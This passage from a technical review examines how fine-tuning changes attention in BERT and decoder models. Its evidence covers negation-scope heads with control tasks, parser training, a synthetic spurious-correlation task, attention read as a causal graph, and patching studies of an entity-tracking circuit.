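Any further training can change a model's attention maps, so a rise in attention along a link is evidence that the model learned that link only if the rise is larger than in a second copy fine-tuned on a control task. The control task uses the same texts and the same kind of labels, but the labels are unrelated to the link. Zhao and Bethard (2020) ran this comparison for negation in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, adapting an idea that Hewitt and Liang had used for classifiers trained on a model's vectors.

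### Attention heads as negation detectors

A negation cue is a word such as "not" or "no", and its scope is the part of the sentence it affects. In "and you know not whether for good or ill", a line from a Sherlock Holmes story, the cue is "not" and the scope is everything except "and". Zhao and Bethard proposed that some attention heads encode scope by having words inside it attend mainly to the cue and other words attend elsewhere. As in Clark and colleagues' test, only the most-attended word counts, so a word is classified as in scope if its largest attention weight in that head is on the cue.

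They scored each head with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the words it picked that really are in the scope) and recall $R$ (the share of the scope it found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The results for BERT-base before any fine-tuning, in percent, were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every word | 34.0 | 100.0 | 50.7 |
| Best fixed offset | 83.5 | 11.6 | 20.4 |
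| Average head | 49.5 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Best head (layer 8, head 4) | 76.2 | 41.5 | 53.8 |

The best head's lead over marking every word is small, but the two methods make very different errors. About three quarters of the words the head picks are correct, compared with one third when every word is marked. In the other three models tested, the best heads had F1 scores between 31.1 and 41.0, which beat the fixed offset but not the rule of marking every word.

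A head that attends to nearby cues could also score well, since words in the scope tend to be close to the cue. To check this, Zhao and Bethard fitted a regression to the attention that each word gave the cue in BERT-base's best head, using only two explanatory variables, the scope label and textual distance. The scope label explained far more of the variance than distance did (207.7 compared with 1.5). A full test of the claim would need far more variables, because the head could still be following something that usually coincides with scope, such as whether a word is in the same clause as the cue.

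This result is unlikely to come from luck in choosing one head out of 144, because the same head also ranked first on a second collection of texts. Those texts were product, book and film reviews, and their scope was marked under different rules.

### Negation training against arbitrary labels

Zhao and Bethard then fine-tuned the models to label each word as inside or outside the scope of negation, using 662 annotated cases from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Braces marked the negation cue in the input. The control task used the same texts but gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, arbitrary label, so the model could only memorize each word's label. They trained ten copies of each model on each task.

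BERT-base learned both tasks well, reaching an F1 of 92.8 on negation scope and an accuracy of 95.9% on the arbitrary labels, counting only words it had seen in training. The copies trained on arbitrary labels scored 35.4 on negation scope, so the control task taught them essentially nothing about it.

This table gives the F1 of the average head as a negation detector:

| Model | Before | After control task | After negation task | Negation minus control |
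|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 | +2.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 | +1.4 |
| BERT-large | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 | −0.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 | +1.7 |

Training on negation raised the average in all four models, with BERT-base and BERT-large both gaining 2.1 points. The control task distinguished these two models. BERT-large gained slightly more from memorizing arbitrary labels than from training on negation, so its rise is not evidence that its attention learned anything about negation.

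Only the two base models did significantly better than their controls. Zhao and Bethard suggest that the large models may represent negation in some other way. This fits BERT-large, which scored higher than BERT-base on the negation task (95.1 compared with 92.8) without any such change in its attention. The result for RoBERTa-large is less clear, because its lead over the control was larger than RoBERTa-base's, but its ten copies varied so much that the lead could be due to chance.

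In BERT-base, the best head improved from 53.8 to 67.7, while the control left it at 53.1. Its precision rose to 82.3% and its recall to 58.6%, so it wasn't just drawing more attention to the cue from every word. The control copies had a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so in a study with one fine-tuned copy, a change of that size in a single head could easily be noise.

Zhao and Bethard also report that the heads that were best before fine-tuning were not the ones that improved most. The rank correlation between a head's initial performance and its improvement averaged only 0.08 in BERT-base and was slightly negative in the other models. However, the head that started out best in BERT-base gained about 14 points, nearly seven times the average, and a correlation across 144 heads is weak evidence about any single one. The improvement was still spread widely, since that head accounts for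 less than 5% of the total gain. Most of the largest gains were in layers 6 to 10.

The improvement also carried over to other texts. Training on the stories raised the correlation between the ranking of BERT-base's heads on the stories and their ranking on the reviews from 0.42 to 0.52. After training on the control task, the correlation was 0.41.

A weakness of the control is that a model can memorize word labels without using context, whereas identifying negation scope requires it to use the marked cue. Part of the gain over the control could therefore come from learning to attend to whatever word is between the braces. A stricter control would be a task that requires context but not negation, such as labeling every word within five positions of a marked word.

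Zhao and Bethard point out that Htut and colleagues, who found little change overall, had no control task for the two links that did improve. One of these, the link between a main verb and an adverbial clause, was the closest thing to a causal dependency in the earlier comparisons. That study also used BERT-large, which gained as much from arbitrary labels as from relevant ones in Zhao and Bethard's experiments.

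### Training BERT to parse

If a model's attention can learn to follow a relation, training the model on that relation should make this easy to see. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this for grammatical relations in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*. They trained multilingual BERT as a parser, a program that finds which word each word in a sentence depends on, and examined its attention before and after training.

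For each head, they scored every pair of words by multiplying the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ by the attention from $j$ to $i$. They then found the tree with the highest total score that connects all the words. The head's accuracy is the percentage of correct links in this tree, ignoring their direction. As a baseline, they linked each word to its neighbors.

They trained one version with all parameters free and others in which only some of BERT's parameters could change. The table shows the accuracy of the best head in four of the 18 languages:

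| Parameters trained | English | Spanish | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Neighbor baseline) | 36 | 40 | 46 | 43 |
| None | 47 | 50 | 48 | 45 |
| Keys | 53 | 59 | 54 | 44 |
| Queries | 66 | 73 | 62 | 45 |
| Keys and queries | 65 | 74 | 64 | 44 |
| Values | 64 | 76 | 63 | 45 |
| Dense layers | 60 | 67 | 65 | 44 |
| All | 71 | 77 | 72 | 42 |

Training all parameters raised the best head's score in 14 languages, left it unchanged in Korean and Turkish, and lowered it in Japanese and Chinese. Ravishankar and colleagues suspect that BERT's tokenization is partly responsible for the exceptions.

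They were surprised that training the query and key matrices, which compute the attention weights, was only modestly effective, judging by the average over all heads, which hardly changed. But the best head improved from 47% to 65% in English, so training these matrices seems to have made a few heads much better at following grammar. Training only the value matrices gave the most consistent improvement, and the largest average improvement in the last few layers.

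The study has no control task, so it doesn't show how much of the change is specific to grammar. The gains in the best heads are probably too large for general training to explain, since memorizing arbitrary labels left BERT-base's best negation head about where it started. The researchers also measured attention on the training sentences, so some of the heads may partly reflect memorization, and accuracy on new sentences could be lower.

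The parser may also not have needed these changes in attention. All versions found about the same share of the correct links on separate test sentences, and Ravishankar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a parser did better with the entire encoder frozen. A parser built on BERT can evidently get most of the information it needs from the original vectors, regardless of how the attention maps change.

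### How attention changes when its own matrices are frozen

When only the value matrices were trained, the best English head improved by 17 points even though the matrices that compute attention weights stayed fixed. The change must have come through the heads' inputs, which depend on the values in earlier layers. The first layer's attention maps therefore can't change, but changes can build up from the second layer on. This fits the finding that the trees became easier to decode only from layer 7 upward.

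For example, suppose a head in layer 10 gives "cat" and "old" equal scores in the row for "chased", so each gets half of the weight. Suppose also that its key matrix responds to a feature that marks a noun as the object of a verb, but the vector at "cat" contains almost none of this feature. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that it adds enough of this feature to raise the score of "cat" by 1, the weight on "cat" rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The head then follows the grammatical link more closely, although its own matrices haven't changed.

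New values can also do the work of a shift in attention without changing any map, as *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, points out. If training multiplies the value vector of token $j$ by a number $c_j$, then

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(c_j v_j) = \sum_j (c_j\,\alpha_{ij})\,v_j$$

Doubling an antecedent's value vector has the same effect on the head's output as doubling the antecedent's attention weight while leaving all other weights unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the attention map would miss the change. In the original experiments with this formula, changing the keys, which does alter the weights, was also tested and consistently gave worse results.

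Other studies suggest that the value matrices matter a lot for task performance. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites research in which training them often gave better results than training the query or key matrices. According to *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism* (2024), LoRA on queries and values often matches or outperforms LoRA on queries, keys, and values. These findings concern task scores rather than attention maps, but they make it plausible that fine-tuning can succeed with little direct change to how a model computes its attention weights.

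### Pictures of a parser's attention

Kondratyuk and Straka (2019), in *75 Languages, 1 Model*, had already looked for changes by eye. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT on grammatical annotations in 75 languages to build a parser called UDify, then compared its attention maps with the original ones on an English sentence. The layer 11 head they show attended mostly to previous words and punctuation before fine-tuning. Afterwards its attention was sparser, and more of it went to neighboring word pieces, prepositions, articles and adjectives. They saw similar changes in 13 other heads.

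This agrees with the decoded trees but adds little to them, because it rests on one sentence and the researchers give no measurements of attention. Many of the words that gained attention are also close by, so these heads may be following position as much as grammar. Kondratyuk and Straka do report a large gain, from 65.5% to 79.7%, in how well a separately trained probe could recover grammatical trees. But the probe used distances between word vectors, so the gain isn't evidence about attention weights.

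### From negation and grammar to reference

Negation is a useful test case because a cue like "not" shares little meaning with the words in its scope, so semantic proximity can't explain why BERT-base's heads get better at linking them. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can strengthen attention along a dependency that isn't based on similar meaning. Zhao and Bethard didn't measure whether attention to similar words falls.

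Reference is harder than negation. Negation has only a few common cues, and the training data marked them, whereas almost any noun can be an antecedent and nothing in ordinary text marks the right one. A negation cue is also in the same sentence as its scope, while a pronoun may refer to something several sentences back. An attention head could therefore learn to find "not" and still be unable to tell whether "it" refers to a trophy or a suitcase.

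Grammatical trees don't cover reference either. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the tree links "it" to "big", not to "trophy". The tree also links "fit" to "big", an effect to its cause, but parser training could strengthen such links even if the model doesn't distinguish causal clauses from other adverbial clauses.

Both experiments also trained models on the same relation that the researchers then looked for in the attention maps. Fine-tuning for chat or summarization doesn't target these relations directly. The gains on negation and grammar show what is possible under favorable conditions, and other fine-tuning may well have a smaller effect or none.

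### Decoders

No one appears to have repeated Zhao and Bethard's experiment on a decoder, which would require changing their measure. In "you know not whether for good or ill", the causal mask prevents "you" and "know" from attending to "not", so a decoder's heads would fail the measure on those two words even if the model interpreted the sentence correctly.

Pretrained decoders already pass information about negation to later tokens. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B, they could tell with almost perfect accuracy from the vector at "amphibian" whether the prompt contained "not". They infer from the vectors, not the weights, that early attention moves this information there. Other studies locate the heads that matter for negation somewhat later. Al Mofael,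 Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, place them mainly in layers 4 to 6 of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports middle to late layers for GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured attention weights in Gemma 3 12B, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. It compared questions like "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?" In one head, attention from the end of the question to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model correctly changed its answer. When the model wrongly repeated the original answer, attention fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

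They also traced how "not" affects the answer by replacing parts of the attention output with the corresponding parts from the same question without "not". The direct path from "not" to the end of the question had almost no effect. Most of the influence went through other words, such as "the capital of". A measure that counts only direct attention to the cue, such as Zhao and Bethard's, could therefore miss most of how a decoder processes negation.

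Yoon and colleagues then trained the model on negated questions with LoRA. On held-out questions of the same kind, the share of correct answers that the model changed when the question was negated rose from 58% to 97%. They evaluated the training by the model's answers. Measuring the same attention heads again after this training, and after training on a control task, would come close to a replication.

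*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after study in a decoder. It compares Llama 2 7B with a version fine-tuned to judge how relevant a passage is to a query, and measures how each model divides its attention, excluding attention to the first token. Fine-tuning generally reduced attention between identical words from layer 11 on, except in the last layer, and increased attention from the passage to the query in layers 8 to 22.

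This fall may mean only that tokens attended less to themselves, not that attention shifted away from semantic proximity, because the measure counts a word as identical to itself. The measure also ignores synonyms. Attention to matching words seems to have remained useful where it connected the passage with the query. The layers where that attention rose most, or fell least, tended to be those where fine-tuning the attention matrices improved the rankings most.

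The rise in attention to the query fits the task, since judging relevance requires comparing the two texts, but it isn't evidence about reference or cause. Perlman and colleagues also had no control task. Training the same model to sort passages by length, for instance, might have reduced attention to identical words just as much.

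## Experiments on causal and misleading words

Most fine-tuning only rewards right answers and doesn't target a relation such as negation or grammar, so it matters more whether such training is enough to move attention to the words that determine the answer. In ordinary text it is often unclear which words those are, so Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, used an artificial task in which they chose those words themselves.

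### The Spurious Token Game

Each text in the Spurious Token Game lists eight attributes of an invented person, with a number for each, and the model has to say whether the person's cancer risk is high or low. Only three of the attributes matter. The risk is high if this score is at least 7.2:

$$f = 1.2 \times \text{smoking} + 0.7 \times \text{weight} - \text{exercise}$$

| Attribute | Role | Value in the training texts |
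|---|---|---|
| Smoking, weight, exercise | causal | random, from 1 to 10 |
| Yellow fingers | spurious | 1.5 × smoking |
| Clothing size | spurious | same as weight |
| Hormones | spurious | 0.5 × exercise |
| Room size, "certain gene" | irrelevant | random, from 1 to 10 |

All values are rounded down. The ordinary test follows the same rules as the training texts. In the shifted test, every attribute has its own random value, so a model that learned to read clothing size instead of weight will make mistakes. These are the accuracies after ordinary fine-tuning, in percent:

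| Model | Test | 400 training texts | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B, all parameters | ordinary | 62.25 | 89.50 | 95.50 |
| | shifted | 53.50 | 60.75 | 65.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | ordinary | 90.50 | 93.25 | 96.00 |
| | shifted | 86.25 | 64.50 | 88.25 |

Han and colleagues averaged TinyLlama's attention maps over all layers and heads. After training on 1,600 texts, the model gave causal and spurious words similar attention weights. Han and colleagues conclude that models tend to learn spurious correlations instead of causes during ordinary fine-tuning.

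But the training texts gave the model almost no reason to prefer the causal words. Weight and clothing size always have the same value, so the data can't favor one over the other. The smoking value can be worked out exactly from the yellow-fingers value, because each smoking value gives a different yellow-fingers value even after rounding. Only exercise is slightly more informative than its spurious partner, since exercise values of 6 and 7 both give a hormone value of 3. If all values from 1 to 10 are equally likely, the best rule that uses only the spurious attributes is right about 97% of the time on the ordinary test. No model scored that high, so a model could have matched the best score without using any causal words.

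*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) cites a proof that no method can generalize to shifted data of this kind without extra information, because spurious and causal factors look the same. A pretrained model has some extra information because it was trained on many texts about smoking and cancer. This may be why Llama did much better than TinyLlama on the shifted test after training on only 400 texts.

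Llama's drop to 64.50% and recovery to 88.25% are hard to interpret because Han and colleagues used a single random seed, and another training run on the same 800 texts might have given a very different result. The choice of test texts can't explain the drop, since the shifted test has 400 texts, which gives a margin of error of at most about five points.

The paper also reports no attention maps from before fine-tuning. TinyLlama may have given causal and spurious words similar weights from the start, or fine-tuning may have raised both. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning shifted attention.

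### A penalty for neglecting causal words

Han and colleagues' remedy, Causal Attention Tuning, adds a term to the training objective that depends on the attention weights. An assistant model first marks which earlier words each important word depends on, following a few handwritten examples. In each row of the averaged attention map that has such marks, $C_i$ is the average weight of the marked tokens and $N_i$ is the average weight of all the others. Training then adds the penalty

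$$L_{\text{attn}} = \sum_i \max\!\left(0,\; r - \frac{C_i}{N_i}\right)$$

where $r$ is a ratio that the researchers choose. The penalty counts for less with each pass through the data.

Suppose a row covers ten tokens. The start token is an attention sink with a weight of 0.70, two causal words have 0.02 each, and seven other words share the remaining 0.26. Then $C_i$ is 0.02, $N_i$ is 0.96/8 = 0.12, and $C_i/N_i$ is about 0.17. With $r = 0.3$, the penalty is 0.13. The penalty reaches zero once each causal word has a weight of about 0.035.

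If that extra weight comes from the start token, the causal words still get slightly less than the other seven, which average 0.037. The penalty therefore sets a minimum for the causal words without requiring them to get more attention than the spurious ones. Han and colleagues mostly used values of $r$ between 0.05 and 0.35, and they report that higher values strengthened TinyLlama's attention to causal words.

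This table shows accuracy on the shifted test without and with the penalty, in percent. The last column is for a harder version of the game, with 14 variables and answers from 0 to 100:

| Model | 400 texts | 800 texts | 1,600 texts | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, all parameters | 53.50 → 63.75 | 60.75 → 66.25 | 65.25 → 77.00 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| TinyLlama, LoRA | 59.25 → 65.50 | 56.75 → 63.50 | 61.50 → 69.50 | 5.9 → 9.3 |
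| Qwen2.5 1.5B, all parameters | 53.50 → 62.50 | 79.00 → 79.00 | 79.75 → 83.25 | 25.4 → 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LoRA | 78.50 → 78.50 | 82.00 → 88.00 | 82.00 → 84.25 | 38.7 → 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 86.25 → 89.00 | 64.50 → 90.50 | 88.25 → 89.25 | 49.6 → 58.5 |

The average gain is 7.6 points, but two results account for more than a third of the total gain. One is Llama's rise from the unusually low score of 64.5% to 90.5%. Two of the 20 comparisons show no gain. On the ordinary test, the penalty lowered Qwen's accuracy from 93.25% to 90.50% with LoRA and 800 texts.

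Raising $r$, which strengthens the penalty, first increased accuracy on both tests and then reduced it. Han and colleagues suggest that too much focus on the causal words disrupts the attention patterns learned in pretraining. For the smaller versions of the game, they searched for a good value of $r$ but list no separate validation set, so they may have chosen it using the test results. That would make the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

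The penalty works partly because it gives the model information that the training texts lack about which words are causal. A useful control would be to mark irrelevant words instead. If accuracy still rose, part of the gain would have come from something other than attention to causes, such as a weaker attention sink.

Han and colleagues also tried the method on math word problems and multiple-choice science questions, with average gains of 1.1 to 2.5 points. A few scores fell, including Qwen's on one set of math problems, which dropped from 70.52% to 68.58%. "Causal" has a looser meaning in these tasks. In a problem about how far people at 659 feet are from the end of a cave 762 feet deep, the marks indicate that the answer should attend to both numbers. The answer depends on them, but neither number causes it in the way smoking causes cancer.

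### Taking misleading words out of the training texts

Another approach is to change the training texts so that misleading words no longer help. In *Learning to Focus*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) call their version causal attention distillation. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". Their students had 1 to 3 billion parameters and their teachers 70 or 72 billion.

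They started with questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student didn't. For each token, they calculated how strongly a tiny change in its vector would affect each model's prediction error. A token counted as "confounding" if the student was much more sensitive to it than the teacher was and both models answered correctly without it. The student then learned to match the teacher on the original question and on copies with one group of consecutive confounding tokens removed.

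For Llama 3.2 3B, the average score on three math tests was 44.3% before training, 50.3% after ordinary distillation and 53.2% with the pruned copies, for which the researchers also pruned earlier parts of the answers. The other two students gained about two points over ordinary distillation. Removing the same number of tokens at random gave lower scores than ordinary distillation on two of the three tests, so the gain depends on which tokens are removed.

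Guo and colleagues also report that removing confounding tokens raised accuracy by over 20% on math training questions without any further training. However, they started from questions that the student had got wrong, so its accuracy could only go up. Almost any change to the wording might have corrected a few answers.

Despite the method's name, its training objective doesn't use attention weights. The researchers say a token receives "attention" from the student when the student's prediction error is sensitive to that token. This sensitivity is closer to causal influence, and it includes effects through the value vectors and feedforward networks. Their only evidence from attention weights is a heat map for one algebra problem, in which the student trained on pruned copies gave more weight to phrases such as "are real" than the ordinarily distilled student. Both students had already been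 fine-tuned, so the heat map doesn't show how fine-tuning changed either of them.

Gui and Ji instead replace the events in a question with random letters, so that the model can't rely on familiar associations between them. They report that models with about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on only 100 such examples, did better on shifted versions of two reasoning tests than models given ordinary fine-tuning and some larger models. They didn't measure whether attention changed.

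### Training only queries and keys

*Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (Cho, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced attention behavior fine-tuning, which acts on attention much more directly. The model gets a prompt with four labeled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and has to label a new one. In some heads, the last token attends mostly to the labels in the examples. Cho and colleagues call all of these induction heads, although the term is also used more narrowly for heads that continue repeated phrases.

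For the last row of each such head, the training objective is

$$L = A\sum_{j \in \text{wrong}} \alpha_j + B\sum_{j \in \text{right}} (1-\alpha_j)$$

where the sums run over the labels that are wrong or right for the new review. Suppose there is one of each, with weights of 0.5 on the wrong label and 0.3 on the right one. With $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$, the loss is 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95. Swapping the two weights lowers it to 0.65.

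The objective doesn't include the model's answer, and training changes only the query and key matrices, using 512 examples per task. Even so, average accuracy over eight classification tasks rose in all nine models that Cho and colleagues tested, for example from 50.1% to 67.7% in GPT-2 XL and from 66.6% to 80.2% in Llama 3 8B. In the middle and late layers, attention moved from the wrong labels, ordinary words and the attention sink to the right labels.

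Because the value matrices and feedforward networks stayed frozen, this is good evidence that changing what heads attend to can improve a model's answers. However, a compressed version of Llama 3 8B did better with ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, averaging 78.3% on the tasks it had trained for, compared with 72.5% with the attention method. Both methods made the model worse at other tasks.

These results show what training can do to attention when the objective specifies where attention should go. Cho and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning, training GPT-2 XL only to give the right answers on SST-2, the film-review task. In the heat maps they show, the fine-tuned model also attended more to the right labels than the pretrained model did.

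This is direct evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can move attention to the words that determine the answer, but it is limited to example prompts for one model and one task, without averages or a control task. As further support, the researchers combined the parameters of the two fine-tuned models by averaging and other methods. Some mixtures scored 89%, compared with 86% for ordinary fine-tuning and 84% for the attention method. The researchers take this as a sign that the two objectives are similar. But both models started from the same parameters and learned the same task, so they might have combined well even if their attention had changed in different ways.

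The contrast with the Spurious Token Game makes sense because attending to "negative" when the right label is "positive" leads to wrong answers, which ordinary training penalizes, whereas attending to clothing size instead of weight causes no errors until the test data change. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same risk more generally. If the training data tie an incidental property to the task, fine-tuning can make a model rely on that property in new ways.

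The shift in GPT-2 XL also doesn't fit the claim that attention moves away from semantic proximity. If the new review is "Fantastic!", the right label is "positive", which is also the label closest to it in meaning. A head that learns to attend more to that label is probably getting better at matching words by meaning.

### Attention as a causal graph

All of these comparisons use raw attention weights, which may be a poor guide to causal structure. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, argue that the weights in a model's last layer contain a causal graph of the text, but that the graph has to be calculated from them.

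They start from a standard linear model of cause and effect. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an independent input of its own. If $G$ is the table of direct effects, $X$ the variables and $U$ their own inputs, then, leaving scaling aside,

$$X = GX + U \quad\Rightarrow\quad X = (I-G)^{-1}U = (I + G + G^2 + \dots)\,U$$

Successive powers of $G$ add the effects along longer chains of causes. An attention head's output, $AV$, has the same form if the attention map $A$ corresponds to $(I-G)^{-1}$ and the value vectors $V$ to $U$. An attention weight then represents one token's total effect on another, including indirect effects.

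If the first of three tokens affects the second, and the second affects the third, each with a strength of 0.5, the last row of $(I-G)^{-1}$ is (0.25, 0.5, 1). Dividing by its sum gives attention weights of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. The third token therefore gives some weight to the first, although there is no direct link between them. Rohekar and colleagues remove such indirect links by testing whether two tokens are still correlated once the others are taken into account. On this reading, Causal Attention Tuning compares attention weights, which include indirect effects, with a table of direct links.

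However, the shared form isn't evidence that attention follows causes, because every attention map in a decoder corresponds to some causal graph, even the map of a model with random weights. One can always divide each row by the token's weight on itself and solve for $G$. An attention sink would appear in the graph as a cause of nearly everything after it.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful for language. Rohekar and colleagues assume that the value vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated so that they can calculate correlations from $A$ alone. They justify this by treating the columns of $W_V$ as independent. But if those columns are random and independent, the covariance of two tokens' values is proportional to the dot product of their input vectors. The assumption therefore fails for tokens with similar vectors, which is the case where one would want to distinguish a causal link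 from closeness in meaning. Attention weights are also never negative, so the method can't represent a cause whose total effect is to reduce something, such as exercise reducing risk in the Spurious Token Game.

The method also assumes that a causal process of this kind produced each text. In a decoder, the graph's links can only run from earlier words to later ones, even when a text states the effect before the cause. The graph can therefore describe how earlier words influence later ones, but not which events in the world caused others.

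Rohekar and colleagues tested the method on a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge film reviews. They looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's judgment. For reviews of 60 tokens, the sets found using the causal graph averaged 3.5 words, compared with 13.1 for a search that followed raw attention weights and 6.4 for an improved version of that search. All three methods check the effect of removing words on the model's output, so the words they find have a causal influence on it. But the graph-based search also tries many combinations of words, which may explain part of its advantage, and finding a smaller set doesn't show that the links in the graph are correct.

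In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, a follow-up on decoders, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) used models trained on the moves of Othello and chess games. They scored how clearly the attention maps separated dependent moves from independent ones. The models were more likely to produce a legal next move when this score was high. With raw attention weights alone, the difference between legal and illegal moves was significant at only one of the sequence lengths tested, but with the full set of tests it was significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. They acknowledge that attention alone supports only conclusions about associations, and that conclusions about causes require further assumptions.

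Neither study compared the recovered graphs with known ones on a large scale. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) made this comparison for TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, using 300 artificial causal systems. Attention from the predicted variable reliably indicated its direct causes, but only in later layers. Links between the other variables were spread across several heads, so no single head revealed them. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer can represent a causal graph in its attention scores. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses gradients instead of raw attention weights, because deep layers mix information from many tokens.

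Because the causal links in the Spurious Token Game are known, it could provide the missing test for a language model. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on texts in which yellow fingers always go with smoking, and another on texts in which they don't. Comparing both with the original would show whether attention moves to "smoking" only when the training data distinguish it from yellow fingers.

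## Circuit studies of reference before and after fine-tuning

Even if a model attends to "smoking", its answer may not depend on that word. Circuit studies test for this dependence by changing values inside the model and checking whether the answer changes. A circuit is a set of attention heads and other components that together carry out one behavior. A few studies have looked for the same circuit before and after fine-tuning.

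### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run. Take two prompts that differ by one letter:

- "The apple is in Box F, the book is in Box Q. Box F contains the"
- "The apple is in Box F, the book is in Box Q. Box Q contains the"

A good model continues the first prompt with "apple" and the second with "book". The researcher runs the second prompt and saves the output of one head at the last token, then runs the first prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the probability of "apple" falls from 0.80 to 0.30, this head's output must influence the answer, because the researcher changed nothing else.

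That influence may be direct or go through later heads. Path patching tests one route at a time by letting the saved output reach only one later head while holding the other heads at their original values. If the probability of "apple" now falls to 0.50, much of the influence goes through that later head.

An earlier head can affect a later one by changing its query, key or value. Adhikari (2025) explains in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* that changes to the query or key alter where the later head attends, while changes to the value alter only what it passes on.

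An attention map doesn't show whether a head affects the model's answer. Two heads might both give "apple" a weight of 0.6, yet patching one might change the answer to "book" while patching the other has no effect. But a small effect from patching doesn't prove that a head is unimportant, because some backup heads become active only when a researcher disables the heads that normally perform the task.

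### Which box holds the apple

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer version of this task. Each prompt describes seven objects in seven boxes labeled with random letters, and the model must say what one of the boxes contains. The paper compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations, Goat on arithmetic problems with LoRA, and FLoat on the same arithmetic problems without LoRA. None of this training was about boxes, so unlike in the experiments on negation and parsing, any improvement came from general fine-tuning.

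To find the circuit in Llama-7B, the researchers patched in values from prompts with a random question, random letters and random objects. With $p$ as the probability of the right answer, they scored each path by

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

In the example above, the fall from 0.80 to 0.50 gives a score of −0.375. They first found the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. After removing heads that contributed little, they had a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. (A few heads act at more than one token and count more than once, so there are 67 different heads, out of 1,024 in the model.)

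| Group | Heads | Token being updated | What the heads attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | box letter in the list | the words around it |
| Position detectors | 20 | box letter in the question | the same letter in the list |
| Position transmitters | 7 | last token | box letter in the question |
| Value fetchers | 40 | last token | the right object |

To complete "Box F contains the", the model moves information from the "F" in the list to the "F" in the question, and from there to the final "the". The value fetchers then attend from "the" to "apple".

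Further patching suggested that most of the detectors and transmitters carry the object's place in the list, not its name or the box's letter. When their outputs were patched in from a prompt whose answer was the third object, the model tended to name the third object in its own list. The link between "F" and "apple" therefore depends mainly on order. Similar meaning couldn't establish the link, because the letters were assigned at random.

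They then ran this circuit alone in each model, replacing the output of every other head with its average. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy:

| Model | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size almost never produced the correct answer. This is strong evidence that the mechanism existed before fine-tuning and that the fine-tuned models still use it.

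It is less clear how much fine-tuning added to the circuit. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat separately, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included 54 of the 72 in Llama's circuit. They conclude that fine-tuning added components. But path patching only ranks heads, so they had to choose how many to start with, and they chose 200 in the fine-tuned models and only 90 in Llama. Some of the difference in circuit size must come from that choice.

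Goat's circuit also works in the original Llama, where it scores 77%, compared with 66% for the full model. Many of the "added" heads could evidently help with the task before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that other heads in Llama make the right answer less likely.

### Where the improvement came from

To find the source of Goat's and FLoat's higher accuracy, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They gave Llama and a fine-tuned model the same prompt, then copied head outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped substantially.

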